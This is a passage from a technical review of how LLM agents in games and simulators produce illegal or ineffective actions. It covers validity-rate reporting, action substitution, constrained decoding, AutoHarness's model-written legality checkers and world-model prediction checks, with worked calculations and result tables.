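The difference between those descriptions matters a great deal. Suppose a task needs 28 valid actions and has a limit of 30 turns. If an invalid action only uses up a turn, the agent can make two and still finish. It would stay within the limit about 98% of the time with a validity rate of 98%, and about 41% of the time with a rate of 90%. The lower rate would matter much less in a task with plenty of spare turns. If any invalid action ended the task, the chances of finishing the 28 actions would fall to 57% and 5%.

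Sometimes the harness replaces an invalid action with a legal one. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this in Werewolf, where a hidden group of werewolves tries to eliminate the other players. A program extracts the action from the model's answer and cleans it up. If the result still breaks the rules, the program chooses a safe legal action where it can.

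In 200 games with 11,724 decisions, the program had to substitute a legal action for the model's proposal 28 times, or 0.24% of the time. The game therefore received only legal actions, even though the model didn't always propose them. The share of games with a failure could be much higher than 0.24%, because each game had about 59 decisions on average. If the 28 failures all fell in different games, a rule that ended a game at the first failure would have cut short 14% of them.

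Substitution can also favour one side. Gao and colleagues point out that if the witch, a player with special powers, fails to give a valid action, the substitute may be a skipped turn. If one werewolf fails to name a victim, the other werewolves can still do so. The same number of failures could therefore hurt the villagers more than the werewolves. The researchers record substitutions separately so that others can check whether they affected the results.

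### When more executable plans are less correct

Making an agent's actions executable can change what the agent was trying to do. In an early example, Huang and colleagues asked language models to write plans for household tasks in ordinary words, then replaced each step with the most similar of the 47,522 steps that their simulator allowed. The model received an example plan for a similar task, and it saw each replacement before writing its next step. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete the task.

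| Model and method | Executable plans | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), own words | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| The same model, with replaced steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), own words | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| The same model, with replaced steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters), own words | 25.9% | 49.4% |
| The same model, after training on example plans | 66.1% | 64.9% |
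| Plans written by people in the simulator's format | 100% | 70.1% |

Replacing the steps made far more plans executable, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 points. Some instructions combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and the method was bad at turning them into a single permitted step. It also stopped some plans too early when it couldn't find a close enough match. Part of the problem was the simulator, which lacked some necessary actions and objects. The judges accepted only 70% of the plans that people wrote in the simulator's format.

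The drop in correctness is uncertain because, for both models, it is only slightly larger than its standard error, assuming the errors in the two ratings are independent. A trade-off between executability and correctness is also not inevitable, since both rose when Huang and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-3 on example plans. That model had learned to write in the simulator's format, so its plans didn't need a separate program to interpret them.

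An agent needs plans that are both executable and correct, and the replacement method clearly produced more of them. Without it, at most 7.8% of the large GPT-3's plans could have been both, because only 7.8% were executable. With it, 73.1% were executable and 66.1% were correct. These add up to 139.2%, so at least 39.2% of the plans must have been both, assuming the two percentages describe the same set of plans. The usable share would therefore have risen at least fivefold, although the plans became less correct on average.

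These models planned without seeing the simulated home and couldn't correct a step after an error. An agent that sees the screen and gets feedback has more chances to find a valid action that fits its intention. A similar pattern still appears in the newer *Slay the Spire* results, where GPT-4o's ERR fell from 72% to 49% when it received help, while its progress rose from one floor to eight. But the help gave GPT-4o new information, whereas Huang and colleagues' method changed the planned steps to fit the simulator, so this isn't a direct test of the same trade-off.

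### What to report with the rate

A validity rate is much easier to interpret if the researchers also report the following:

- **The test and its error rate.** Readers need to know whether an action had to be legal, change the screen or change the game, and who or what judged it. If a test wrongly passes one failed click in ten, an agent whose clicks all fail will still score 10%.
- **What counts as one action.** A rate for single clicks isn't comparable with a rate for stored sequences or whole plans.
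- **Which proposals the rate includes.** The model's first answers should have their own rate, before the harness repairs, filters or replaces any of them. Gao and colleagues' count of substitutions is a good start, though their program also cleans up answers before that point.
- **What help the agent had.** In Wang and colleagues' tests on the household simulator ALFWorld, for example, every observation included a list of the commands that were currently allowed. That makes it easier to propose a valid one.
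- **What an invalid action costs.** The report should also give the turn limit and the longest series of failures, which would reveal whether the agent got stuck.
- **How many runs there were, and how much they varied.** Close results need more than three runs per game.
- **How often the agent succeeded.** For a long game, this could be the number of levels or floors cleared, or the share of actions that made progress.

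EPGA already collects most of the data needed for the last item, because its VLM judges every action for a match and for progress. Liu and colleagues could report how often each combination occurred. Successfully opening a Civilopedia page would then count as a match without progress, and a missed click would count as neither.

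## Can illegal actions be caught before they reach the environment?

A harness can reject an illegal action before the environment receives it, but only if it can determine which actions are legal. The simplest methods use a list of allowed actions that a person or the game supplies. AutoHarness, a method from Google DeepMind, instead has a language model write a program that checks each action.

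### Listing the legal actions in the prompt

The easiest method is to give the model a list of legal actions to choose from. In the card game from earlier, the list would contain "play Strike", "play Guard" and "end turn", but not "play Heavy Blow". This can help a lot. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model learning tic-tac-toe earned an average return of 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without it.

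Giving a model a list of legal actions doesn't guarantee that it will choose one. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) put every legal move in the prompt on each turn, and models still made illegal ones, more often in Connect Four and chess than in tic-tac-toe. They usually recovered, and hardly any model lost a game by making ten illegal moves in a row.

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had over 50 models play chess against an opponent that moved at random. The models could call a function that returned the legal moves, but those without special training in reasoning still lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions, for example by using up three attempts without choosing a valid action. Reasoning models lost 24% of their games this way.

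The researchers then changed how two of the reasoning models got the list. In the table, a score of 100 means the model won every game, and 50 means it won and lost equally often.

| Access to the legal moves | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| On request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| None | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini clearly did worse without the list. o4-mini did better with no list than when it had to call a function to get one, perhaps because the extra call caused more trouble than working out the moves. Each score comes from only 30 games, so o4-mini's 13-point difference could also be due to chance.

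### Restricting what the model can write

A stricter method prevents the model from writing anything that isn't allowed. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how constrained decoding intervenes at each one:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
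2. A program checks which tokens could still lead to an allowed command.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws the next token from those that remain.

This guarantees a command in the allowed form, but someone still has to define what is allowed. A fixed rule such as "play, followed by the name of a card" would let Heavy Blow through. To block it, the program needs a list of allowed commands that changes with the player's hand and energy. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities.

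Constrained decoding can also change which legal action the model chooses. Suppose the player holds only Guard and Heavy Blow and doesn't have the resources to play Heavy Blow. The model starts its command with "Play" 80% of the time and ends the turn the other 20%. After "Play", it continues with "Heavy Blow" 90% of the time.

| Command | Model's own probability | After removing the illegal command | With token-by-token restriction |
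|---|---|---|---|
| Play Heavy Blow | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Play Guard | 8% | 29% | 80% |
| End turn | 20% | 71% | 20% |

The model assigns a higher probability to ending the turn than to "Play Guard", the other legal command. But because "Play Guard" is legal, the program lets the model write "Play" and then forces it to continue with "Guard". *GrammarRL* (2026) attributes this problem to each decision being local, meaning that the program checks whether a legal ending exists but not how likely the model was to choose it. Correcting this exactly is generally impractical for long outputs. When the list of legal moves is short, a harness could avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the complete commands.

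### Replacing an action with the nearest allowed one

A harness can also let the model write freely and then match its output to the closest step on a list of allowed steps. Huang and colleagues used this method to make household plans more executable, though it also made them somewhat less correct. A second language model turns the proposed step and every allowed step into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program then chooses the allowed step with the best combined score, based on its similarity to a proposed step and how probable that proposed step was under the first model. If the best score is too low, the plan stops there.

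The largest model's plans were executable only 73% of the time with this method, even though every step came from the simulator's list. The list contains every step the simulator can ever carry out, including those that are illegal at the moment. For example, "grab milk" is on the list even when the fridge is closed. So the method mainly fixes commands that the simulator can't parse.

A list of currently legal steps would solve that problem but could produce worse substitutions. If a mail program has no "archive" command, for example, the nearest match might be "delete".

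### Having the model write the checker

In August 2025, Google's competition platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight language models. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that Kaggle's chess arena does not give models a list of legal moves. A model loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in four attempts.

*Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 by forfeit for illegal moves, each within eight moves. Sometimes it located the pieces correctly but was wrong about how they move, and sometimes it misread the position. Only one of that day's four matches had more checkmates than forfeits. Illegal moves also caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Kaggle competition, according to Lou and colleagues.

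People often write checkers by hand to prevent such losses, but every new game needs another one. With AutoHarness, which Lou and colleagues introduced in March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the checker itself. For each game, it writes two functions in the programming language Python:

- `propose_action` receives the board as text and returns an action that should be legal.
- `is_legal_action` receives the board and an action, and returns True or False.

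The first versions usually contain mistakes, so AutoHarness improves them by trial and error:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps each. A run stops if the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. AutoHarness selects up to five failed steps and combines their error messages.
3. The model receives these errors with the old code and writes a new version.
4. The cycle repeats until every move is legal or time runs out.

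The model rewrites only the functions that were wrong. Suppose `propose_action` suggests Heavy Blow when the player has one unit of energy, and the game rejects it. If `is_legal_action` returned True, the model rewrites both functions. If `is_legal_action` returned False, it was right, so the model rewrites only `propose_action`.

A new version can be worse than the old one, so AutoHarness keeps all the versions in a tree, where each branch is a rewrite of an earlier version. It chooses which version to rewrite next by Thompson sampling, a method for balancing promising options against uncertain ones. For each version, it draws a random number from a range of plausible values for how good that version is, then picks the version with the highest number. This usually selects versions that make mostly legal moves but sometimes selects others, which helps when the best version so far is hard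 to improve.

An agent can use the finished code in three ways:

| Mode | What the code does | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Produces a set of legal actions | Ranks them |
| Verifier | Checks the model's action and, if it is illegal, asks again with a warning | Proposes an action |
| Complete policy | Chooses the action | Nothing during the game |

Lou and colleagues used the verifier for most of their experiments. In this mode, the language model still makes all the strategic decisions, and the code only rejects illegal moves.

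### How well the agents played

Lou and colleagues wrote code to check moves in 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and Blackjack. They removed the list of available moves from games that normally show one, so the code couldn't copy it. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in every game.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker then played the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. It also won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without a checker. Pro had no checker, so its losses don't show that Flash was better at strategy. Matches in which both models had checkers would test that.

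The next table shows average rewards in 16 one-player games, where 1 is the maximum. It also shows the results for PegJump, one of those games, because they affect the averages so much.

| Agent | Average reward, 16 games | Reward in PegJump | Legal moves in PegJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 | 0.221 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 0.325 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 0.682 | 83% |
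| Flash with verifier | 0.745 | 0.782 | 98% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 0.844 | 0.429 | 78% |
| Code-only policy | 0.870 | 1.000 | 100% |

Two thirds of Flash's gain from the verifier came from PegJump and the sliding puzzle Rush Hour, where it often made illegal moves. But its reward also rose by about 0.1 in two games where it had made no illegal moves without the verifier. Those gains are probably due to chance, since each average comes from only 20 matches.

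Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the code-only policy, but AutoHarness trained this code to earn rewards as well as to avoid illegal moves. Training took 89 rounds on average. The Minesweeper policy starts near the centre, uses the numbers to work out which squares are safe, and guesses the least risky square when it finds none. The code costs almost nothing to run, while testing the two GPT-5.2 versions cost about $640.

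The policy's lead over GPT-5.2-High depends on one game, PegJump. Without it, GPT-5.2-High would lead 0.872 to 0.861. GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the policy in three, and they tied in eight.

Blocking illegal moves doesn't make the legal ones better. Training a model to make more legal moves may not improve their quality either. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), training raised a chess model's share of legal moves from 38% to 61%, but the model found the best move in only 9–10% of positions at every stage.

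### How far to trust the 100%

The test for each game consisted of ten runs of 1,000 steps, or 10,000 steps without an error. Suppose each step had the same chance p of being illegal, independently of the others. The probability of no errors would then be

(1 − p)^10,000,

which is below 5% if p is above 0.03%. So the error rate would probably be lower than that.

But the steps aren't independent. The same code chooses every move, so it may keep visiting similar positions and never reach one where a rare rule applies. A more cautious calculation treats each run as a single observation. After ten runs without an error, the true share of runs containing one could still be as high as 26%.

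A low average error rate can also hide a rule that a model often breaks. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on positions from the board game Ludo after giving them the rules. Qwen-Plus chose illegal moves only 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the roll would have moved a piece past the finish.

The perfect score also applies only when the code proposes the moves. When Flash proposed them and the code checked them, illegal moves still got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games. The worst result was in the Fifteen Puzzle, where 96.6% of moves were legal. Flash may have reached positions that hadn't come up in the code's own runs, or run out of retries. Lou and colleagues nevertheless state in their summary that the harness prevents all illegal moves.

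The 145 games also overlap, since they are versions of about 55 different games, and 13 of them are versions of one dice game. Lou and colleagues report that training took 14.5 rounds on average, but only across the 32 games they used to compare agents. The number of rounds varied widely, and the variation suggests that luck plays a large part. The standard version of the board game Breakthrough took 2 rounds, while a version with a smaller board took 136. Standard chess took 64 rounds, but two variants took 16 and 19.

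An overly strict checker could also get a perfect score, because the score counts only illegal moves that get through. If a chess checker rejected castling and the code never proposed it, every move would still be legal. A model using that checker would receive a warning whenever it tried to castle. Researchers could detect this problem by testing the checker on legal moves from real games and reporting how many it accepts.

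*EvoSafeHarness* (September 2026) gives more weight to this risk. It also has a program write and improve a harness, but the harness is meant to stop attackers from misusing an agent rather than to enforce a game's rules. It adapts the harness to each model, because rules strict enough for one model can block too much useful work by another. A separate reviewer rejects rules that only exploit quirks of the benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against hidden malicious instructions, the harness scored 82.8% for useful work and let no attacks succeed. An earlier defence, CaMeL, also stopped every attack but scored only half as high for useful work.

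AutoHarness writes separate code for each game, and the code can contain assumptions that don't hold elsewhere. The Minesweeper policy, for example, assumes that the board has ten mines. Lou and colleagues also left out nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia and Codenames. A program can check whether a chess move follows the rules, but it is much harder to define an illegal sentence in a conversation.

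### Learning the rules without an error message

AutoHarness depends on the game to report illegal moves, but an agent that works only through the screen normally gets no such report. Since no click is illegal in itself, the checker would have to examine the intended action, such as "play Heavy Blow", before the agent turns it into a click. The checker still couldn't prevent the click from landing in the wrong place.

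The checker would also need a description of the current state. AutoHarness's functions receive the board as text, so a screen agent would first have to read the cards and the energy counter from a screenshot. In *LMAct* (2024), models mostly made legal tic-tac-toe moves when they saw the board as text, but the Gemini 1.5 models made up to about 60% illegal moves when they saw it as an image. Newer models read images much better, but a checker that receives the wrong energy value will still give the wrong answer.

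Some games display a message such as "Not enough energy" or grey out cards that the player can't play. A VLM could read these signs and turn them into error messages for the code. If a game has no such signs, the agent could take an unchanged screen to mean that the action was illegal, but missed clicks and animations make this unreliable.

AutoHarness's training method would have trouble with such unreliable reports. It ends a run at the first illegal move and stops training only when every move is legal. If a screen check wrongly reported just 1% of legal moves as illegal, correct code would have a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps. The model would keep receiving requests to fix code that already worked. A version for screens would need to tolerate occasional errors, for example by acting only on failures that recur in similar situations. XENON does something similar for *Minecraft*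 actions by counting successes and failures.

Speed would also be a problem. At two seconds per click, the 10,000 steps in ten full runs would take about five and a half hours on one copy of a game. Lou and colleagues hope to apply AutoHarness to games with images, but all their experiments so far use text.

### Do the newest models still make illegal moves?

Language models do make illegal moves, though rarely in ordinary chess. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a small independent leaderboard that includes models released as recently as November 2026. Models receive the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, a model gets one more attempt, and it loses the game if that is illegal too. The last column below estimates how many 40-move games would include at least one illegal first attempt, assuming that errors are independent.

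| Model | Legal first attempts | Games played | Games with an illegal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 99.8% | 13 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 99.6% | 118 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 61 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 98.2% | 11 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking) | 95.3% | 287 | 85% |

Most of these errors wouldn't make the newest models forfeit a game, because the models can usually correct themselves on the second attempt. Kaggle's rules allow four attempts, so forfeits should be even rarer there. But if a single illegal action ended the task, even GPT-6 Astra would fail nearly one game in five.

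GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, is far weaker than GPT-6 Astra at most tasks, but it makes legal chess moves about as often. Its training text probably contained a lot of chess games. A high rate of legal moves in chess may therefore come largely from familiarity with the game, and may not carry over to unfamiliar games.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models on positions unlike those that arise in normal play. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of them, even though it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as in familiar positions. The rules are the same in both kinds of position, although a person who knows them might need longer to check a move in a strange one. In Lou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2-High was similarly uneven, making only legal moves in 14 of the 16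 one-player games but illegal moves more than a fifth of the time in PegJump.

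## Is it better to check the predicted next state than to check that something changed?

Checking only that something changed can't distinguish an action that worked from one that did something else. An agent can catch more errors by predicting the next state before it acts and comparing the prediction with what it observes. How useful this check is depends on how accurate the predictions are. They are often wrong, even in simple games, and a wrong prediction can make the check reject an action that worked.

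### What the prediction adds

*A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen game as one of its test environments. A cook carries ingredients to chopping boards, chops them, puts them on a plate and delivers the dish. Suppose an agent in a game like this tries to chop a tomato on a board, but the cook picks it up instead. A check that something changed would pass because the board is now empty, but a check of the predicted state would fail because the agent predicted a chopped tomato on the board.

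A world model M predicts the next state from the current state and the action:

ŝ′ = M(s, a).

The check for change passes when the actual next state s′ differs from the state before the action, s, and the prediction check passes when s′ matches the predicted state ŝ′. An agent that sees only the screen has to compare predicted and actual observations instead.

| What the agent predicts | What happens | Check for change | Prediction check |
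|---|---|---|---|
| The cook chops the tomato | The cook chops the tomato | Pass | Pass |
| The cook chops the tomato | The cook picks it up | Pass | Fail |
| The cook chops the tomato | Nothing | Fail | Fail |
| A full board won't take a second ingredient | Nothing | Fail | Pass |

In the last row, the agent is testing a rule of the game, and the lack of change confirms its prediction. So the prediction check also accepts some actions that a check for change would reject.

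The VLM judge in SAG-Agent and EPGA makes a similar comparison, but it writes down the expected change only after receiving both screenshots. If the agent records its prediction before it acts, the result can't influence the prediction.

Agents can also use predictions to choose an action. In lookahead, which most of the experiments below measure, the agent predicts the results of several possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. Lookahead requires more accurate predictions than checking does, because an over-optimistic prediction can lead the agent to choose a bad action. An agent that checked the same prediction after acting would still detect the failure, because the predicted success wouldn't appear.

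### Predictions from the language model itself

The easiest way to get a prediction is to prompt the agent's own language model for one, which researchers call self-simulation. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests whether this helps in ALFWorld. The agent writes a note about each possible action, uses the note to rate that action from 1 to 9, and takes the highest-rated action. The experiment varies only the notes.

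They first tested 1,590 single decisions. Each offered four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. A planning program worked out which action was best. Choosing at random would have been right about 26% of the time.

| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
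| The model's own predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result, without any newly visible objects | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The true results improved the choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the models' own predictions made almost no difference. Swapped predictions made the choices clearly worse, so the models were using the notes.

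Chen and Chen trace the problem to predicting whether an action can be carried out. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was standing at a garbage can, where it had just seen a CD it needed. It predicted that going to the same garbage can would reveal the CD, which raised its rating of this useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above its rating for picking up the CD. The true result, "Nothing happens", would have lowered the rating to 5.04.

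Qwen and Gemma made this mistake for only about a quarter of the impossible actions. But they mostly predicted failure when they had already given the impossible action the lowest rating, so the prediction added little. A stronger model's predictions can help a weaker model. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, while Llama's predictions made both larger models worse.

Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before predicting its result was of limited use. Llama's false predictions of success fell from 86% to 32%, but it now also predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked, and its choices did not improve.

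The results were different over whole games. The next table shows the share of 134 games that each agent completed within 40 steps.

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act without rating the options | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Rate the options without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Rate them with a reminder of what the agent last saw there | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Rate them with the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
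| Rate them with the true results | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen did about as well with self-simulation as with the true results, with a difference of two games. Yet its predictions were often wrong. When Qwen went somewhere new because it had predicted that the target object was there, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without lookahead.

Chen and Chen conclude that the notes mainly bring back information from earlier in the game at the moment the model needs it. A reminder with no prediction in it gave Qwen two thirds of the benefit. With self-simulation, Qwen also returned less often to places it had already searched. Gemma's results are less encouraging because its predictions only offset the harm done by the rating step. Each percentage comes from a single run of the 134 games.

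The models were poor at predicting which objects an action would reveal, with an overlap between predicted and true objects of 0.16 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A check that required the whole prediction to match would therefore reject most successful searches. This suggests comparing the prediction with the outcome only on whether the action took effect. In ALFWorld, however, the message "Nothing happens" already shows when an action had no effect, so a simple check for change would do nearly as well.

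### Adding facts from experience

A model may predict better if it has a list of facts from earlier attempts. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes short facts after each attempt, such as "(1,0) is a hole" in a game about crossing a frozen lake. The agent includes these facts in the prompt when it proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates how good those results are. By default, it considers up to four actions at a time and looks three moves ahead.

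The agent also uses predictions to check the facts. It again predicts each next step of the attempt it has just finished, with the new fact in the prompt, and keeps the fact only if the predictions become more accurate. For example, if the agent fell into the lake when it moved down from the start, the fact about the hole at (1,0) helps the model predict the fall. This is a weak test because the fact comes from the same attempt, so the agent also discards facts that the next attempt contradicts.

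On one frozen lake, the agent reached the goal on its fifth attempt. A standard agent without such a memory failed 83 times and repeatedly fell into the same holes.

Holt and colleagues also ran their agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks. A score of 100 is the best result any tested method achieved on a task.

| Agent | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 46.9 ± 4.1 |
| With facts | 68.1 ± 5.8 |
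| With facts and lookahead | 71.5 ± 6.1 |

The facts account for most of the improvement. Lookahead added 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

### Predictions from a program

A language model can instead write the world model as a program. A program gives the same answer each time, and people can read its rules. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, tried this with four old Atari games. Their system works in four steps:

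1. It records play as a list of objects, with their positions before and after each action. It reads these from the game's memory.
2. It selects the most informative moments, such as those when objects appear, vanish or touch, and stores only what changed.
3. A language model receives these examples with a description of the game's objects, controls and layout, and writes a Python program that simulates the game.
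4. The system tests several such programs on other recorded moments and keeps the most accurate one.

A second language model then plays the real game. On each turn, it receives the program's prediction for every available action and chooses an action. To measure the program's accuracy, the researchers held the same button down for 8 frames (16 in *Skiing*) in the program and in the real game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player's character ended up on the same pixel in both.

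The table compares Mind-Studio with PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs for separate rules. The language model Qwen3-Coder-480B chose the actions in every case. Accuracy refers to the actions it chose, and the last column shows its results with perfect predictions from the game itself.

| Game | Accuracy: PoE-World | Accuracy: Mind-Studio | Result: PoE-World | Result: Mind-Studio | Result: perfect predictions |
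|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (subgoals) | 0.3% | 48.7% | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| *Assault* (score) | 68% | 95% | 42 | 84 | 21 |
| *Alien* (eggs) | 48% | 50% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *Skiing* (gates) | 17% | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Mind-Studio's predictions were far more accurate, but the language model choosing the actions got no further in the game. Even perfect predictions didn't help, so the limit was probably that model. Claude 4 Sonnet, choosing actions in its place, reached all eight subgoals with perfect predictions but only five with Mind-Studio's, which were correct 66% of the time. Better predictions can therefore help if the model choosing the actions is good enough to use them.

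Dong and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their view that accuracy is a useful guide to success. The more accurate source did at least as well in 44 of 56 comparisons between sources of predictions, but 28 of those 44 were ties. It did better in 16 and worse in 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Each result also comes from a single playthrough, which may explain why perfect predictions produced the lowest score in *Assault*.

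### Testing a program that simulates a game

A wrong rule in the program can cause false alarms whenever the agent uses it as a check. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to write complete game engines, and they needed an automatic way to test its code. AutoHarness mostly needs code that determines which actions are legal, but these engines also have to produce the next state, each player's observations and the final rewards. The researchers use four kinds of test:

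1. **Form.** The code must run and contain all the required functions.
2. **Random play.** In 100 random playthroughs, the engine must never crash. The same action in the same state must always have the same result, except where the rules involve chance. There must be legal actions until the game ends, and none afterwards.
3. **Scenarios.** A stronger language model reads the rules and writes about five example games, including wins, draws and attempts at illegal moves. The engine's score depends on how many of them it reproduces.
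4. **Hidden information.** In games such as poker, the engine must be able to generate a complete history of play that fits what one player has seen.

An engine can pass the first two tests with the wrong rules. If its "chop" action always put the tomato in the cook's hand, it would still run without crashing and give consistent results. Only a scenario that involved chopping would expose the mistake. The scenarios can also be wrong, since they come from a language model's reading of the rules and not from the real game. An agent that has no written rules has to test its program on recorded play instead, as Mind-Studio does.

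### Planning over recorded steps

An agent can avoid guessing by using only results it has already observed. Mu and colleagues do this in LLMEGQT, a system that tests whether players can complete the quests in a game. Quests change often during development, and rewriting test scripts by hand is slow. LLMEGQT works as follows:

1. A language model reads the quest, such as "make a tomato salad", and splits it into subgoals.
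2. It turns the subgoals into actions and plays the game many times, with some random variation.
3. The system records every step as a state, an action and the state that followed. Together, these steps form a graph.
4. A path-finding algorithm searches the graph for the shortest routes from the start of the quest to its completion.

If two attempts pass through the same state, the algorithm can join the first part of one to the last part of the other, so the shortest route may be one the system has never played from start to finish. In a hard kitchen task, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in two of ten attempts on its own and needed 19 steps on average. The graph from repeated exploration contained five complete routes, the shortest with 16 steps. Mu and colleagues note that this isn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much the graph improves the success rate.

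The whole system did much better than older methods on hard tasks. With GPT-5, it completed the hard kitchen task in all ten runs, using an average of 782 interactions with the game. A genetic algorithm used about 174,000 interactions and a reinforcement-learning agent used 35,000, but neither completed the task.

The graph supplies the expected result of each step for a prediction check. If the recorded result is a chopped tomato but the cook picks the tomato up instead, the agent can find the new state in the graph and plan a route from there. But the graph contains no prediction for an action that nobody has tried in that state. The agent also can't use the graph to reach a goal that the language model never reached. In a ten-stage *Minecraft* quest, GPT-5 always got through the fifth stage, got through the ninth 30% of the time and never finished the tenth.

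A route made entirely of observed steps can still fail for several reasons:

- **The game involves chance.** Mu and colleagues assume that each action has one fixed result. If each of 16 steps gave its recorded result only 95% of the time, the whole route would work 44% of the time.
- **Two different states look the same.** The algorithm may join two attempts at a point where the screens match but something hidden differs, such as the time left to serve an order. The tests avoided this problem because the system could read the full state of the game.
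- **The game has changed.** An update can alter the result of a recorded step. For a tester, this kind of failure is useful because it may reveal a bug.
- **The agent carries out a step badly.** A screen agent may miss the button that worked before.

### Should an agent stop when a prediction fails?

An agent that plans many moves at once has to decide what to do when one of them has an unexpected result. Banwait built an agent called Sarbloh for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its language model writes Python code that can send up to 100 moves at a time and can include a function that predicts the board after each move.

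Banwait writes in the paper's introduction that execution halts as soon as a prediction fails. The algorithm later in the paper works differently, and the text beside it confirms that execution continues. For each move, Sarbloh does the following:

1. It predicts the next board. If the prediction function crashes, Sarbloh stops without sending the move.
2. It sends the move and reads the real board.
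3. If the two boards differ outside the status display, and this is the first mismatch in the sequence, it logs the move and the cells that differ. It then carries on.
4. It stops if the level is complete or the game is over, or if the same move has changed nothing twice in a row. An optional rule also stops it when the board returns to an earlier state.

The language model receives the logged mismatch at the end of the sequence and can then correct its prediction function. It receives only the first mismatch, which makes sense because one wrong prediction often causes others.

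Banwait didn't compare this design with one that stops at the first mismatch. A simple calculation shows when stopping should pay. Suppose m moves remain, and making a new plan costs as much as r moves. Let q be the probability that the mismatch has ruined the rest of the plan. Stopping always costs r. Continuing costs nothing if the plan still works, but otherwise the agent wastes m moves and has to make a new plan anyway. So stopping is cheaper when

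r < q(m + r).

If making a new plan takes as much work as two moves and there is a 10% chance that the old plan is ruined, the agent should stop with 20 moves left (2 < 2.2) but continue with five left (2 > 0.7). If the chance is 50%, it should stop in both cases.

ARC-AGI-3 scores count moves but not thinking, so r is zero for scoring and stopping looks better. But Sarbloh had nine hours in the competition to play all the games on one graphics processor, so each new plan used time it needed elsewhere.

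The calculation also assumes that the remaining moves are merely wasted. The case for stopping is stronger if they can do lasting harm. In the kitchen, an agent that carried on after picking up the tomato might serve it whole. In ordinary software, it might delete the wrong file. But an unexpected result early in an unfamiliar game may be harmless, and the agent may learn something from the remaining moves.

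Frequent interruptions can also change how the model plays. When Banwait switched on the rule about returning to an earlier board, the share of calls that sent only one move doubled from 8.9% to 17.8%. Sarbloh completed 52 of 97 levels with the rule and 50 without it. It might be better to stop on a mismatch only if it affects something the next moves depend on. The agent would stop if the tomato was in the wrong place, but not if a different floor tile lit up.

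### When the action worked but the prediction was wrong

A mismatch between the predicted and actual next state can come from a failed action or from a faulty world model. Suppose 5 out of 100 actions fail and all five cause a mismatch. If the world model correctly predicts 95% of the successful actions, it will cause about five false alarms, so half of the alarms will be false. At Mind-Studio's 48.7% accuracy in *Montezuma's Revenge*, there would be about 49 false alarms for the same five failures. Allowing an error of a few pixels would probably remove many of these false alarms.

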